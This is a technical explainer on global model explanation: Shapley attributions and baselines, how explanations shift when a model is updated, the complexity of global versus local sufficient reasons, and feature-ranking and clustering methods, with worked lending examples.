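# Global model explanation and how explanations change when a model is updated

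## Global explanations, attributions and model versions

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. For example, a lender's credit-scoring model takes an applicant's income, existing debt, years of credit history and number of late payments, and returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. Those four quantities are the model's features, one applicant's values form an input, and the score is the prediction. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the scores fit the outcomes of earlier loans. A person can read the parameters of a very small model directly. If the model multiplies income by 0.5 and adds the result to the score, each extra unit of income raises the score by 0.5. Chen, Covert and colleagues note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that large tree ensembles and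 neural networks perform so many operations that nobody can find a feature's role by inspecting the parameters.

Explainable AI tries to describe such models, and it sorts its descriptions by scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as that an applicant scored low mainly because her credit history is two years long. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines a global explanation as one that covers the model and its logic as a whole. A global explanation of the lender's model might be that credit history matters most and that extra income stops helping above $90,000.

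Explaining a model as a whole is ambitious, and most methods in use do less than that. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes global methods as accounts of a model's average behaviour across a dataset. On that reading, a global explanation always depends on both the model and the population. The same model can have quite different averages for first-time borrowers and mortgage holders.

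Lenders also replace their models, often on a schedule. So we need to ask whether a global explanation can be both short enough to read and faithful to the whole model, and if it can, whether it remains accurate after the next update.

### Three ways to score a feature

Much of the evidence on both questions comes from feature attributions, which give each feature a score for its contribution to one output. Three kinds cover most of what follows, and a toy version of the loan model with only two features is enough to show how they differ. Let the score be

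0.5 × income + 2 × history + 0.05 × income × history,

with income in thousands of dollars and history in years. An applicant with an income of 60 and 10 years of history scores 30 + 20 + 30 = 80. For comparison, take an ordinary applicant with an income of 40 and 4 years of history, who scores 36. The gap to explain is 44 points.

The gradient is the slope of the output at the applicant's values. Another thousand dollars of income would add 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1 point, and another year of history would add 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5 points. Gradients take little computation for a neural network, but they describe only very small changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can move a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the function is flat at that point. If the lender's model stopped rewarding income above 50, this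 applicant's gradient for income would be zero, although her income up to 50 had earned her points.

Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records the drop in output. With her income set to 40, the applicant scores 60, so income gets 20. With her history set to 4, she scores 50, so history gets 30. The two attributions add up to 50, which is 6 more than the gap. Those 6 points come from the product term and exist only because both features are above the baseline. Occlusion counts them once for each feature.

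The Shapley value removes the double counting. In game theory, it divides a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company that splits its profit among employees whose value depends on which team they are in. For a model, the calculation starts with the baseline applicant, switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the score. With income first, the score goes from 36 to 50 and then to 80, so income adds 14 and history adds 30. With history first, it goes from 36 to 60 and then to 80, so history adds 24 and income adds 20. The averages are 17 for income and 27 for history, which sum to 44, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

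For d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others count as absent. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order; with two features it is always one half.

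Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and each player's score in a sum of games is the sum of their scores in the separate games. This uniqueness is much of the appeal of SHAP, the family of methods that applies the formula to models. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies only after someone has decided how v(S) handles absent features.

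The formula also requires a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ combinations of present and absent features, which is four for the toy model and about a million for 20 features. The structure of tree ensembles allows a faster exact calculation. For most other models, programs sample some of the combinations or orders at random, so two runs on the same model and applicant can return slightly different numbers. Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks, avoids the combinations by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It also gives 17 and 27 for the toy model, though the two methods do not agree in general.

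These scores are all local. To measure a feature's global importance, analysts average the size of its Shapley values over many inputs (mean absolute SHAP), or shuffle its values across the dataset and measure how much worse the model performs (permutation importance).

### Compared with whom?

Income's 17 points are relative to a baseline applicant who earns 40. If the baseline income rises to 50 and nothing else changes, the baseline score becomes 43, income's Shapley value falls to 8.5 and history's rises to 28.5. Income loses half its attribution even though the model and the applicant are the same.

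Sarpong and Commey give an even starker example, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets the full attribution and the first gets none, because the first is already at its final value. Both answers are correct for their baselines. Every attribution that adds up to a prediction needs a baseline, whether or not it is stated. The raw gradient doesn't need a separate one because it compares the input with points immediately around it.

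Many programs use zero as the default reference value, which can be a poor choice. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with gender among its features and explain the same prediction for the same man under two codings. Gender gets an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, but −10 when men are coded as 1, which looks like evidence that being male lowers the prediction. Using the average as the reference value makes the coding irrelevant in this example, but the average of a gender column represents a person who is half male and half female, and the data contain no such person. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference value.

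The usual remedy is to compute the attribution against many real people, the reference population, and average the results. A Shapley attribution is then roughly the average effect of setting a feature to the applicant's value. This helps, but it still requires choosing a population, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) raises the question of which distribution to average over. Using all customers, last year's applicants or approved applicants gives three different comparisons.

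SHAP values also depend on how absent features are filled in. The marginal approach draws their values from the reference population regardless of the features already present. This can produce unrealistic combinations, such as an applicant with a very high income and a student's debts. The conditional approach draws only from people who match the applicant on the features already present. Its combinations are realistic, but it shares credit among correlated features even when the model ignores some of them, so a lender could see a positive attribution for a feature that its model never uses. The two approaches agree when features are independent, which is rare in lending. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) discusses how Shapley values can differ for the same model. A report of the SHAP value of income is incomplete unless it states the reference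 population and how absent features were treated.

### Kinds of update

A model version is one trained state of a model. Here, A is the version before an update and B is the version after it. Developers can update a model in several ways.

| Update | What the developer changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | The random choices made during training | Data, settings, architecture |
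| New data | Records added, deleted, corrected or drawn from a later period | Settings, architecture |
| Fine-tuning | Parameters, by further training that starts from those of version A | Architecture |
| Changed settings | For example the learning rate, or the penalty on large parameters | Data, architecture |
| Replaced architecture | The size of the network, or the type of model | Data |

The seed, the least familiar of these, is a number that determines the outcome of the random steps in training. For *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model with identical settings and a different seed each time. The seed controlled three things that no developer would list as design decisions: the order of the training texts, which units the training procedure temporarily switched off, and the starting values of the final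 classification layer.

How many of a model's predictions change depends on how the model is changed. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained small neural networks on four tabular datasets and produced eight families of changed models, with 25 variants of each network in each family. Retraining on a random resample of the training data changed 4.92% of test predictions on average. A new architecture changed 4.69%, and a new seed alone changed 4.57%. Small random changes to the parameters changed only 0.95%. The study concerns counterfactual explanations, which can tell a rejected applicant, for example, what to change to get approved, but these percentages measure changes in the models' predictions.

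Real updates combine several kinds of change. A lender that rebuilds its model each January probably has new data and a new seed, and perhaps a new learning rate. Because 4.57% is so close to 4.92%, it would be rash to attribute every difference to the data. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore reused the original seed in every family except the one meant to test the seed's effect.

Authors disagree on how broadly to define "model change". The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the typical definition as new parameters in an unchanged architecture, which excludes the last row of the table. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition for language models, which includes larger scale, training on human feedback and a new prompt. A new prompt does not change the parameters,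 so under the survey's definition it changes the input and does not create a new version.

### Stability and robustness

The applicant's explanation could change completely because her income goes from $60,000 to $60,100, or because the lender installs version B while nothing about her changes. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) uses "robustness" for the first problem, where the model is fixed, and "stability" for the second, where the model changes.

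The distinction is useful but far from universal. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) uses "robustness" to cover changes to the input, the model and the explanation method's own settings. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses "stability" for the effect of small random noise on the input. Readers therefore have to check which experiment produced a given stability score.

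Low stability can reflect a change in the model rather than a fault in the explanation. Meyer and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that her low salary was the main reason for her rejection, and who sets about raising it. Meanwhile, an update makes her credit score the main factor. Both explanations may have been accurate when she received them, and the first would have been false of the new model. She still has good reason to object to the update.

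### A fair comparison of two versions

The simplest way to see what an update did to an explanation is subtraction. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, define the attribution change for an input x as

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x).

For the result to measure the effect of the update, the two terms must differ only in the model. Hemmat and Fatemi use the same test inputs, preprocessing, baseline, explained output and attribution method for both versions.

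The baseline is the easiest of these to get wrong, because software often recomputes it from the latest training data. If average income among applicants rose from 40 to 50 between the two versions, income's attribution in the toy model would drop from 17 to 8.5 even if version B were an exact copy of version A. The explained output should also be the same for both versions. Suppose a model sorts loans into "approve", "refuse" and "refer to staff", and the two versions disagree about an applicant. Explaining each version's own decision could then mean comparing the reasons for a refusal with the reasons for an approval. Hemmat and Fatemi use the class that version B predicts when scoring both versions.

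According to Sarpong and Commey, when two explanation methods give different results for one model, the difference is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. The same principle applies when one method is used on two models. For language models, Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for an "aligned measurement space", such as the same set of prompts for both versions.

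They also ask for placebo controls, to separate the effect of a particular update from ordinary drift in training. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well (a Rashomon set), and retraining may produce another of them. The lender's obvious placebo is version A retrained with a new seed. If income's attribution differs as much between those two models as between A and B, the lender can't conclude that the new data caused the change.

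## Why a whole model is harder to explain than one prediction

A global explanation has to be short and still accurate for everyone the model scores. A local explanation is easier because it concerns one applicant with known feature values. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) compares it to a doctor explaining one patient's diagnosis instead of everything she knows about medicine. Fixing some of the variables makes the formula shorter. The toy loan score from the previous section, 0.5 × income + 2 × history + 0.05 × income × history, becomes income + 20 for anyone with 10 years of history, so each extra thousand dollars adds one point. No single number is right for the whole population, because the same thousand dollars adds 0.5 points for an applicant with no history and 1.5 points for one with 20 years.

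*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a general version of this. In the proof, an explanation can be at most k bits long, and its error is its largest disagreement with the model. The best global explanation of that length also works as a local explanation for the inputs near any one applicant, and its error on those inputs cannot be larger than its error on all inputs. The best local explanations of the same length are therefore, on average, at least as accurate as the best global one. The result does not show how big the difference is or where it comes from.

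### Different rules for different people

One reason a whole model is harder to explain is that it may follow different rules in different parts of the population. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model that depends on x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and on x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. A global list of important features would include all five, although no prediction uses more than three.

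For example, in *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trained models on hourly bike rentals from 2011 and 2012. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so one average curve for the hour of the day cannot have both shapes. The researchers measured how far the curves for individual records departed from the average curve, then used an algorithm to split the data into regions where the curves agreed better. For gradient-boosted trees, one level of splitting left 30% of the disagreement, and three levels, which allow at most eight regions, left 4%. The figures were similar for a neural network and a random forest.

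On this dataset, a few regions accounted for most of what the single summary missed. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes such regional explanations as a bridge between local and global ones. They work best when effects change abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues warn that if an effect changes smoothly, the explanation may need too many regions to stay short.

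Local attributions also have trouble when a model behaves differently in different regions. Suppose a model gives homeowners one point for every thousand dollars of savings above the average, and gives renters 0. Half the population own their homes, and savings are independent of ownership. A renter with savings $10,000 above the average scores 0. If the Shapley calculation adds her savings before her renter status, the average score rises from 0 to 5, because half of the people in the comparison are homeowners, who would score 10 with her savings. If it adds her renter status first, her savings contribute nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so it attributes 2.5 points to her savings, even though they did not affect her prediction.

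Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen in piecewise linear models generally, and they count it as a failure of local Shapley values. A defender could reply that the Shapley value is designed to compare the renter with the whole population. Either way, the attribution for one prediction contains information about other people's rules. Amoukou and Brunel also point out that global importance measures have better-developed statistical theory.

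Some patterns are easier to explain globally than locally. If the loan score jumped by 30 points at two years of credit history and were flat elsewhere, one rule would cover every applicant. A local linear explanation for an applicant with six years of history could have a slope of zero and miss the jump. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, argue that global rules suit such jumps, while local explanations suit smooth effects. They also say that one of the main challenges for global rules is covering enough of the input space.

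### Opposite effects cancel

A feature can matter for every prediction and still have an average effect of zero. In the model f = x₁·x₂, where the two features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, changing x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 if x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 if x₂ is −1.

The average output is 0 when both features are absent. It is still 0 when only x₁ is present, because x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Whichever feature is added second therefore gets credit for the whole output, x₁x₂. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of x₁x₂/2.

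| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The mean signed attribution in f is 0 for both features, which makes them look irrelevant. The mean absolute attribution is 0.5, which shows that both matter. But neither average distinguishes f from the additive model g = x₁/2 + x₂/2, which has the same two averages. A higher x₁ always raises the output of g, whereas in f the direction of the effect depends on x₂.

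Still, f has a short and exact global explanation: the output equals x₁ when x₂ is +1, and −x₁ when x₂ is −1. An explanation that gives only one number per feature can't express this rule.

The format also requires a choice about how to credit an interaction to the features involved. Herbinger and colleagues distinguish three conventions. The pure effect of x₁ is its effect when all other features are absent, which is 0 in this model. The full effect is everything that disappears when x₁ is removed, which is x₁x₂. The Shapley value is a partial effect and assigns half of the product to each feature. The same choice arises in local explanations, as when occlusion counted 6 points of the loan applicant's score twice. For a whole model, the choice can determine whether a feature appears to matter at all. In the bike-rental model, the working-day feature contributes only through interactions,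 so it has some importance under a full measure but none under a pure one.

A global score also depends on the population, so two features that tie in one population can differ in another. Suppose the model stays the same and x₁ is still evenly split, but x₂ is now +1 for 90% of people. The mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and that of x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Most people now have the usual value of x₂, so it explains little of why their predictions differ from the average. A global score uses the population both as the reference for each attribution and as the group to average over. Here the whole shift comes from the reference. Under the old reference every attribution has a size of 0.5, so changing only the group would leave both scores at 0.5.

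### Features that settle the answer

All these difficulties concern summaries that people are meant to read. Computer scientists have also studied the narrower question of how much computation it takes to find an explanation that meets an exact definition. Local explanations don't always take less computation to find than global ones.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies models that take yes-or-no features and return one of two classes. A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix one prediction, so that changing the other features can't change it. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that does this for every possible input.

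Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, income alone is a local sufficient reason, and so is the guarantor alone. Neither is sufficient globally, because the decision depends on the guarantor when income is low and on income when there is no guarantor. The only global sufficient reason is therefore income and guarantor together.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can flip the prediction if their values change. For the applicant with both advantages, both features must change to produce a rejection. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive reason could flip the prediction while the supposedly sufficient set stayed fixed.

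This turns the search for a global sufficient reason into the known problem of finding a hitting set, a set that shares at least one element with every set on a list. Bassan and colleagues give the list {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single feature appears in all three sets, but {2, 4} is a hitting set because each of them contains 2 or 4. The smallest hitting set for all the local contrastive reasons is the smallest global sufficient reason.

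The example illustrates hitting sets, but its list cannot be complete for a real model. The sets {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} are also hitting sets, whereas Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction. If they change one at a time, the flip happens at one of the two steps, so one of the features can flip some input's prediction by itself. A complete list therefore contains a single-feature set for every feature that can do this, and a hitting set must include all of those features. Together they form the unique minimal reason.

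The proof assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. If a lender stored income in both dollars and euros, and considered only records where the two amounts agreed, an explanation could use either column.

Local reasons can far outnumber global ones. Consider a model with 20 yes-or-no features that approves anyone with at least 10 yeses. If an applicant has 20 yeses, any 10 of them guarantee approval, so there are 184,756 different smallest reasons for that prediction. Bassan and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of smallest local reasons grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n for n features. The model has only one global reason, but it contains all 20 features.

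### Which explanation is harder to compute?

A task is polynomial if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete tasks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete and Π₂ᵖ-complete tasks to be harder still. These classifications describe the worst case, so a task may be much easier for a particular model. The table gives the results of Bassan and colleagues, some of which come from earlier work. It lists the local task first and the global task second. The decision-tree results also cover a somewhat broader class of diagrams.

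| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | polynomial / coNP-complete | NP-complete / polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | polynomial / coNP-complete | polynomial / polynomial | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a feature is redundant | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |

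A linear model is harder to explain as a whole than one prediction at a time, as intuition suggests. To explain one prediction, an algorithm can rank the features by their contributions and collect the largest until the rest cannot change the result. To explain the whole model, it must determine whether each feature could ever affect a prediction. Suppose that features are worth whole numbers of points and that approval takes 100. A feature worth one point matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 99. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem on which Bassan and colleagues base their hardness proof.

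For decision trees and neural networks, however, the global task is easier than the local one. A local search may have to compare exponentially many sets of features to find the smallest. The global reason is unique, so an algorithm can start with all the features and try dropping each one in turn, and the order doesn't affect the answer. Checking whether a feature can be dropped is fast for a decision tree but coNP-complete for a neural network, which is why the task remains hard for neural networks. The global task takes about one run of a verification program per feature, whereas the local search could need exponentially many.

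Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones depends on how an explanation is defined. Bassan and colleagues also consider necessary features, which belong to every sufficient reason. In neural networks, checking whether a feature is necessary takes polynomial time for one input and is coNP-complete for all inputs. For counting how often a prediction stays the same when some features are fixed, the local and global versions belong to the same complexity class in all three types of model.

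*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies a different concept with a similar name. A global necessary reason is a condition that every input in a given class satisfies. For example, if a lender's model approves only men, then being male is a necessary reason for approval, and the lender has found a bias.

For linear models this is easy to check by giving an applicant who is not male the most favourable value for every other feature and seeing whether the score reaches the threshold. Calautti and colleagues show that the check needs very little memory for linear models and decision diagrams, and is therefore fast. For neural networks it is coNP-complete, and checking that a condition is the most specific one available is harder still. So how hard it is to explain a linear model globally can depend on the definition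 of explanation.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that most of the local and global explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general, but that some can be solved efficiently when, for example, the explanation is small or the model has few rules.

### Allowing some exceptions

A single exception disqualifies a set of features as a sufficient reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes this rule by requiring only that the prediction stay the same with some minimum probability, such as 90%. The global version averages this probability over the population, which makes the problem more orderly.

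The lender described earlier requires a high income or a guarantor. If half of the applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a guarantor, the model approves three quarters of them. Suppose one approved applicant has a low income and a guarantor. If no features are fixed, a random applicant gets the same result as she does with probability 0.75. Adding her low income as a fixed feature makes the local explanation worse, reducing this probability to 0.5, because applicants with a low income are approved only if they have a guarantor.

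The global probability, unlike the local one, never falls when a set gains a feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove this property, called monotonicity. For example, two random applicants get the same result with probability 0.625 when no features are fixed, 0.75 when they have the same income level, and 1 when they also match on the guarantor.

In the example, income adds more when the guarantor is already in the set (0.25) than when it comes first (0.125). For sufficient reasons and independent features, a feature's gain never shrinks as the set grows, so the function is supermodular. For contrastive reasons, the gain never grows, so the function is submodular. The local functions have none of these properties in general.

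Because of monotonicity, an algorithm can drop features one at a time until no more can be removed, and no smaller set within the remaining one will work. If the population is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time. The local version is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. When the features are also independent, a simple algorithm can find a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For local sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP. Under the relaxation, however, the minimal global reason is no longer unique, and there can again be exponentially many.

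But a fixed dataset covers only a tiny part of a large input space, and an explanation fitted to it may miss interactions. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) therefore consider every combination of feature values, assuming that the features are independent. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal global set of at most k features. Its running time stays manageable as the number of features grows, provided that the number of values per feature, the required precision and k are fixed. The corresponding problem for a single prediction is hard even for decision trees.

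The model x₁·x₂ shows why Koriche and Bounia needed a new algorithm. Two inputs that match on one feature still get different outputs half of the time, as if they matched on nothing. A greedy search adds the single most helpful feature at each step, but here neither feature helps until both are included. In tests on larger versions of this product, their algorithm found the best set of features in all 130 runs, while greedy search found it in 7 of 120. On nine real datasets the gap was much smaller, with 246 successes out of 270 for their algorithm and 211 for greedy search. On the five datasets they report in detail, greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible.

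### Short or faithful

Global explanation is harder when the summary must be both short and faithful, but not for every formal task. A global explanation that is easy to compute may not be worth reading. The model that counts yeses has a unique global sufficient reason of 20 features, and a loan officer learns from it only that the model uses every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that strict global reasons often include nearly all the features. A feature can be left out only if it never affects any prediction, so postcode must be included even if it decides just one possible application in a million. Even a small set doesn't show how the model uses the features. For example, the set is {x₁, x₂} whether the model multiplies the two features or adds them.

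Rao proves that an explanation substantially simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same complexity. The result follows almost directly from this definition, and it guarantees only one disagreement, possibly among millions of inputs. How much accuracy a short explanation loses depends on the model.

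An explanation can describe a whole model exactly by listing every input the model accepts, but that list can be exponentially long. Calautti and colleagues left "or" out of their language for conditions partly because it would allow such lists.

Koriche and Bounia measure the trade-off on neural networks trained on real data. They define error as the probability that two random inputs get different predictions despite matching on the chosen features. On Credit-G, a loan dataset with 20 features, the best three are the status of the applicant's checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. Two applicants who match on these three get different predictions 24.7% of the time, and with five features the error is 21.7%. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, the error falls from 13.8% with three features to 11.0% with five.

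These figures depend on treating features as independent, which can be badly wrong. The three features chosen for COMPAS are whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Treating these as independent gives some probability to people who are both over 31 and under 25.

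## Ranking features across a whole dataset

The usual short explanation of a whole model is a ranked list of its features. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used such lists. The developers used them to check that a model relied on sensible features, to choose features for closer study, and to tell colleagues what the model had learned.

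An analyst can rank features by averaging local attributions, which shows how far each feature moves the model's outputs, or by removing each feature and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. The two rankings can differ sharply. Suppose a lender's model has picked up a quirk in its training data and adds 20 points to the scores of applicants born on even-numbered days. That feature gets a large average attribution, but removing it would slightly improve the predictions.

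### Averaging local attributions

The mean absolute SHAP value of feature i is

Iᵢ = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ(x)|,

where the sum runs over the n inputs x in the dataset. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling. But the average still mixes how strongly a feature acts with how many people it acts on.

Suppose a past bankruptcy takes 10 points off an applicant's score, and 5% of applicants have one. Time at the current address moves every score by 0.6 points, up for half of applicants and down for the rest. Measured against a baseline applicant with no bankruptcy and a typical time at her address, bankruptcy has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Time at the address has a value of 0.6 and ranks higher, although bankruptcy changes the score almost 17 times as much for the 5% of applicants who have one.

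Even this order depends on the reference. If the lender compares each applicant with the whole population, the average bankruptcy effect of −0.5 becomes the zero point. Applicants with a bankruptcy then get −9.5, and everyone else gets +0.5 for not having one. The mean absolute value is 0.05 × 9.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.95, and half of it comes from applicants who have never been bankrupt. Bankruptcy now ranks above the address.

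Rare but strong effects also occur in real models. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the risk of death on 14,407 people and 79 features. They looked at many individual attributions together instead of one average per feature, and found risk factors with a large effect on a small number of people. The standard SHAP software can make such a group visible by drawing each person's attribution as a dot. But as Okeson and colleagues point out, nobody can compare these plots for hundreds of features, so developers summarize each feature with a single number.

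Okeson and colleagues therefore kept the ranked list and varied the number behind it.

| Statistic | How to calculate it | What puts a feature near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Average size of its attributions | A large effect on average |
| Range | Largest attribution minus smallest | A strong effect on at least one person |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | A strong effect on a sizeable group |
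| Frequency in the top three | Share of people for whom it has one of the three largest attributions | A leading role for many people |

In the lending example with the baseline applicant, bankruptcy has a range of 10 and the address a range of 1.2. The typical range is less dependable here because the share of applicants with a bankruptcy, 5%, is exactly the cut-off. The typical range for bankruptcy would be 10 if 6% of applicants had a bankruptcy and zero if 4% did.

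The researchers tried the four statistics on two models. One used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was among the top three for 34%.

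The other model used data from NHANES, a long-running US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore probably matters for a substantial group of patients, while the red cell count's large range may come from a few outliers.

Seven of the ten developers then took part in a second interview. Each saw a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual attributions, and answered three questions: what the model had learned, how to explain it to someone outside the field, and how to start debugging it. They then answered the same questions using a notebook that also included the other three rankings.

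The extra rankings made participants less confident, and one no longer knew which chart to trust. Okeson and colleagues count the lower confidence as a success because most of the first answers had relied on a few features at the top of one chart. The plots in the first notebook already showed the full distributions but had not prevented overconfidence.

Five of the seven treated disagreements between the rankings as something to investigate. One traced capital gain's changing rank to outliers. Another used the top-three ranking to pick a feature for closer study and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20. Such a reading is hardly possible and suggests missing or mistyped values.

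Okeson and colleagues recommend letting developers compare several rankings, but they want more research on how to present them because participants worried about how long comparing them would take. The evidence for this recommendation is thin. All participants saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of their new doubt may have come from hearing the same questions twice. The study also did not assess whether participants' second descriptions of the model were more accurate than their first.

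### Clustering the explanations

All four statistics describe one feature at a time, so they can miss that a model uses different combinations of features for different inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Averaging the explanations highlights the centre of the image, which is not very informative.

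Their alternative, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups similar explanations instead of averaging them:

1. For every image of a class, such as "horse", compute a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is.
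3. Apply spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. A large gap between eigenvalues suggests that the heatmaps fall into clearly separate groups.
4. Look at the heatmaps in each group and judge whether the strategy makes sense.

The researchers applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They found that the classifier used four strategies to identify horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a line of text naming the photograph's source, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this text, and nobody had noticed it before. The classifier had high test accuracy because the test pictures carried the text too.

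A cluster shows only that some explanations resemble one another, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images. Cutting the text out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

SpRAy also revealed a flaw that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

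*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests SpRAy on a planted shortcut. Half of the handwritten zeros were red, and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, one classified by colour and one by shape. The study notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explain why they chose spectral clustering. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections by drawing the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, so that people can look for groups by eye.

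These groups make the explanation longer, and a person still has to interpret each one, but a strategy that covers a fifth of the images stays visible.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Unlike SHAP values of the output, loss-based measures take into account whether the output is correct. They compare the model's average loss with and without a feature, using a loss function L such as the squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome y.

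| Measure | Formula for feature i | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | E[L(y, f(x̃ᵢ, x₋ᵢ))] − E[L(y, f(x))] | How much worse does this model predict with scrambled values of the feature? |
| Leave-one-out importance | E[L(y, f₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ))] − E[L(y, f(x))] | How much worse does a new model predict if it never has the feature? |
| SAGE | Shapley value of v(S) = E[L(y, f_∅)] − E[L(y, f_S(x_S))] | What share of the model's predictive power comes from the feature? |

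Here E is the average over the population, x₋ᵢ stands for all features except i, and x̃ᵢ is a value of feature i from a randomly chosen person. The model f₋ᵢ is trained without feature i. The function f_S is the original model's average prediction when only the features in S are available, and f_∅ is its average prediction with no features.

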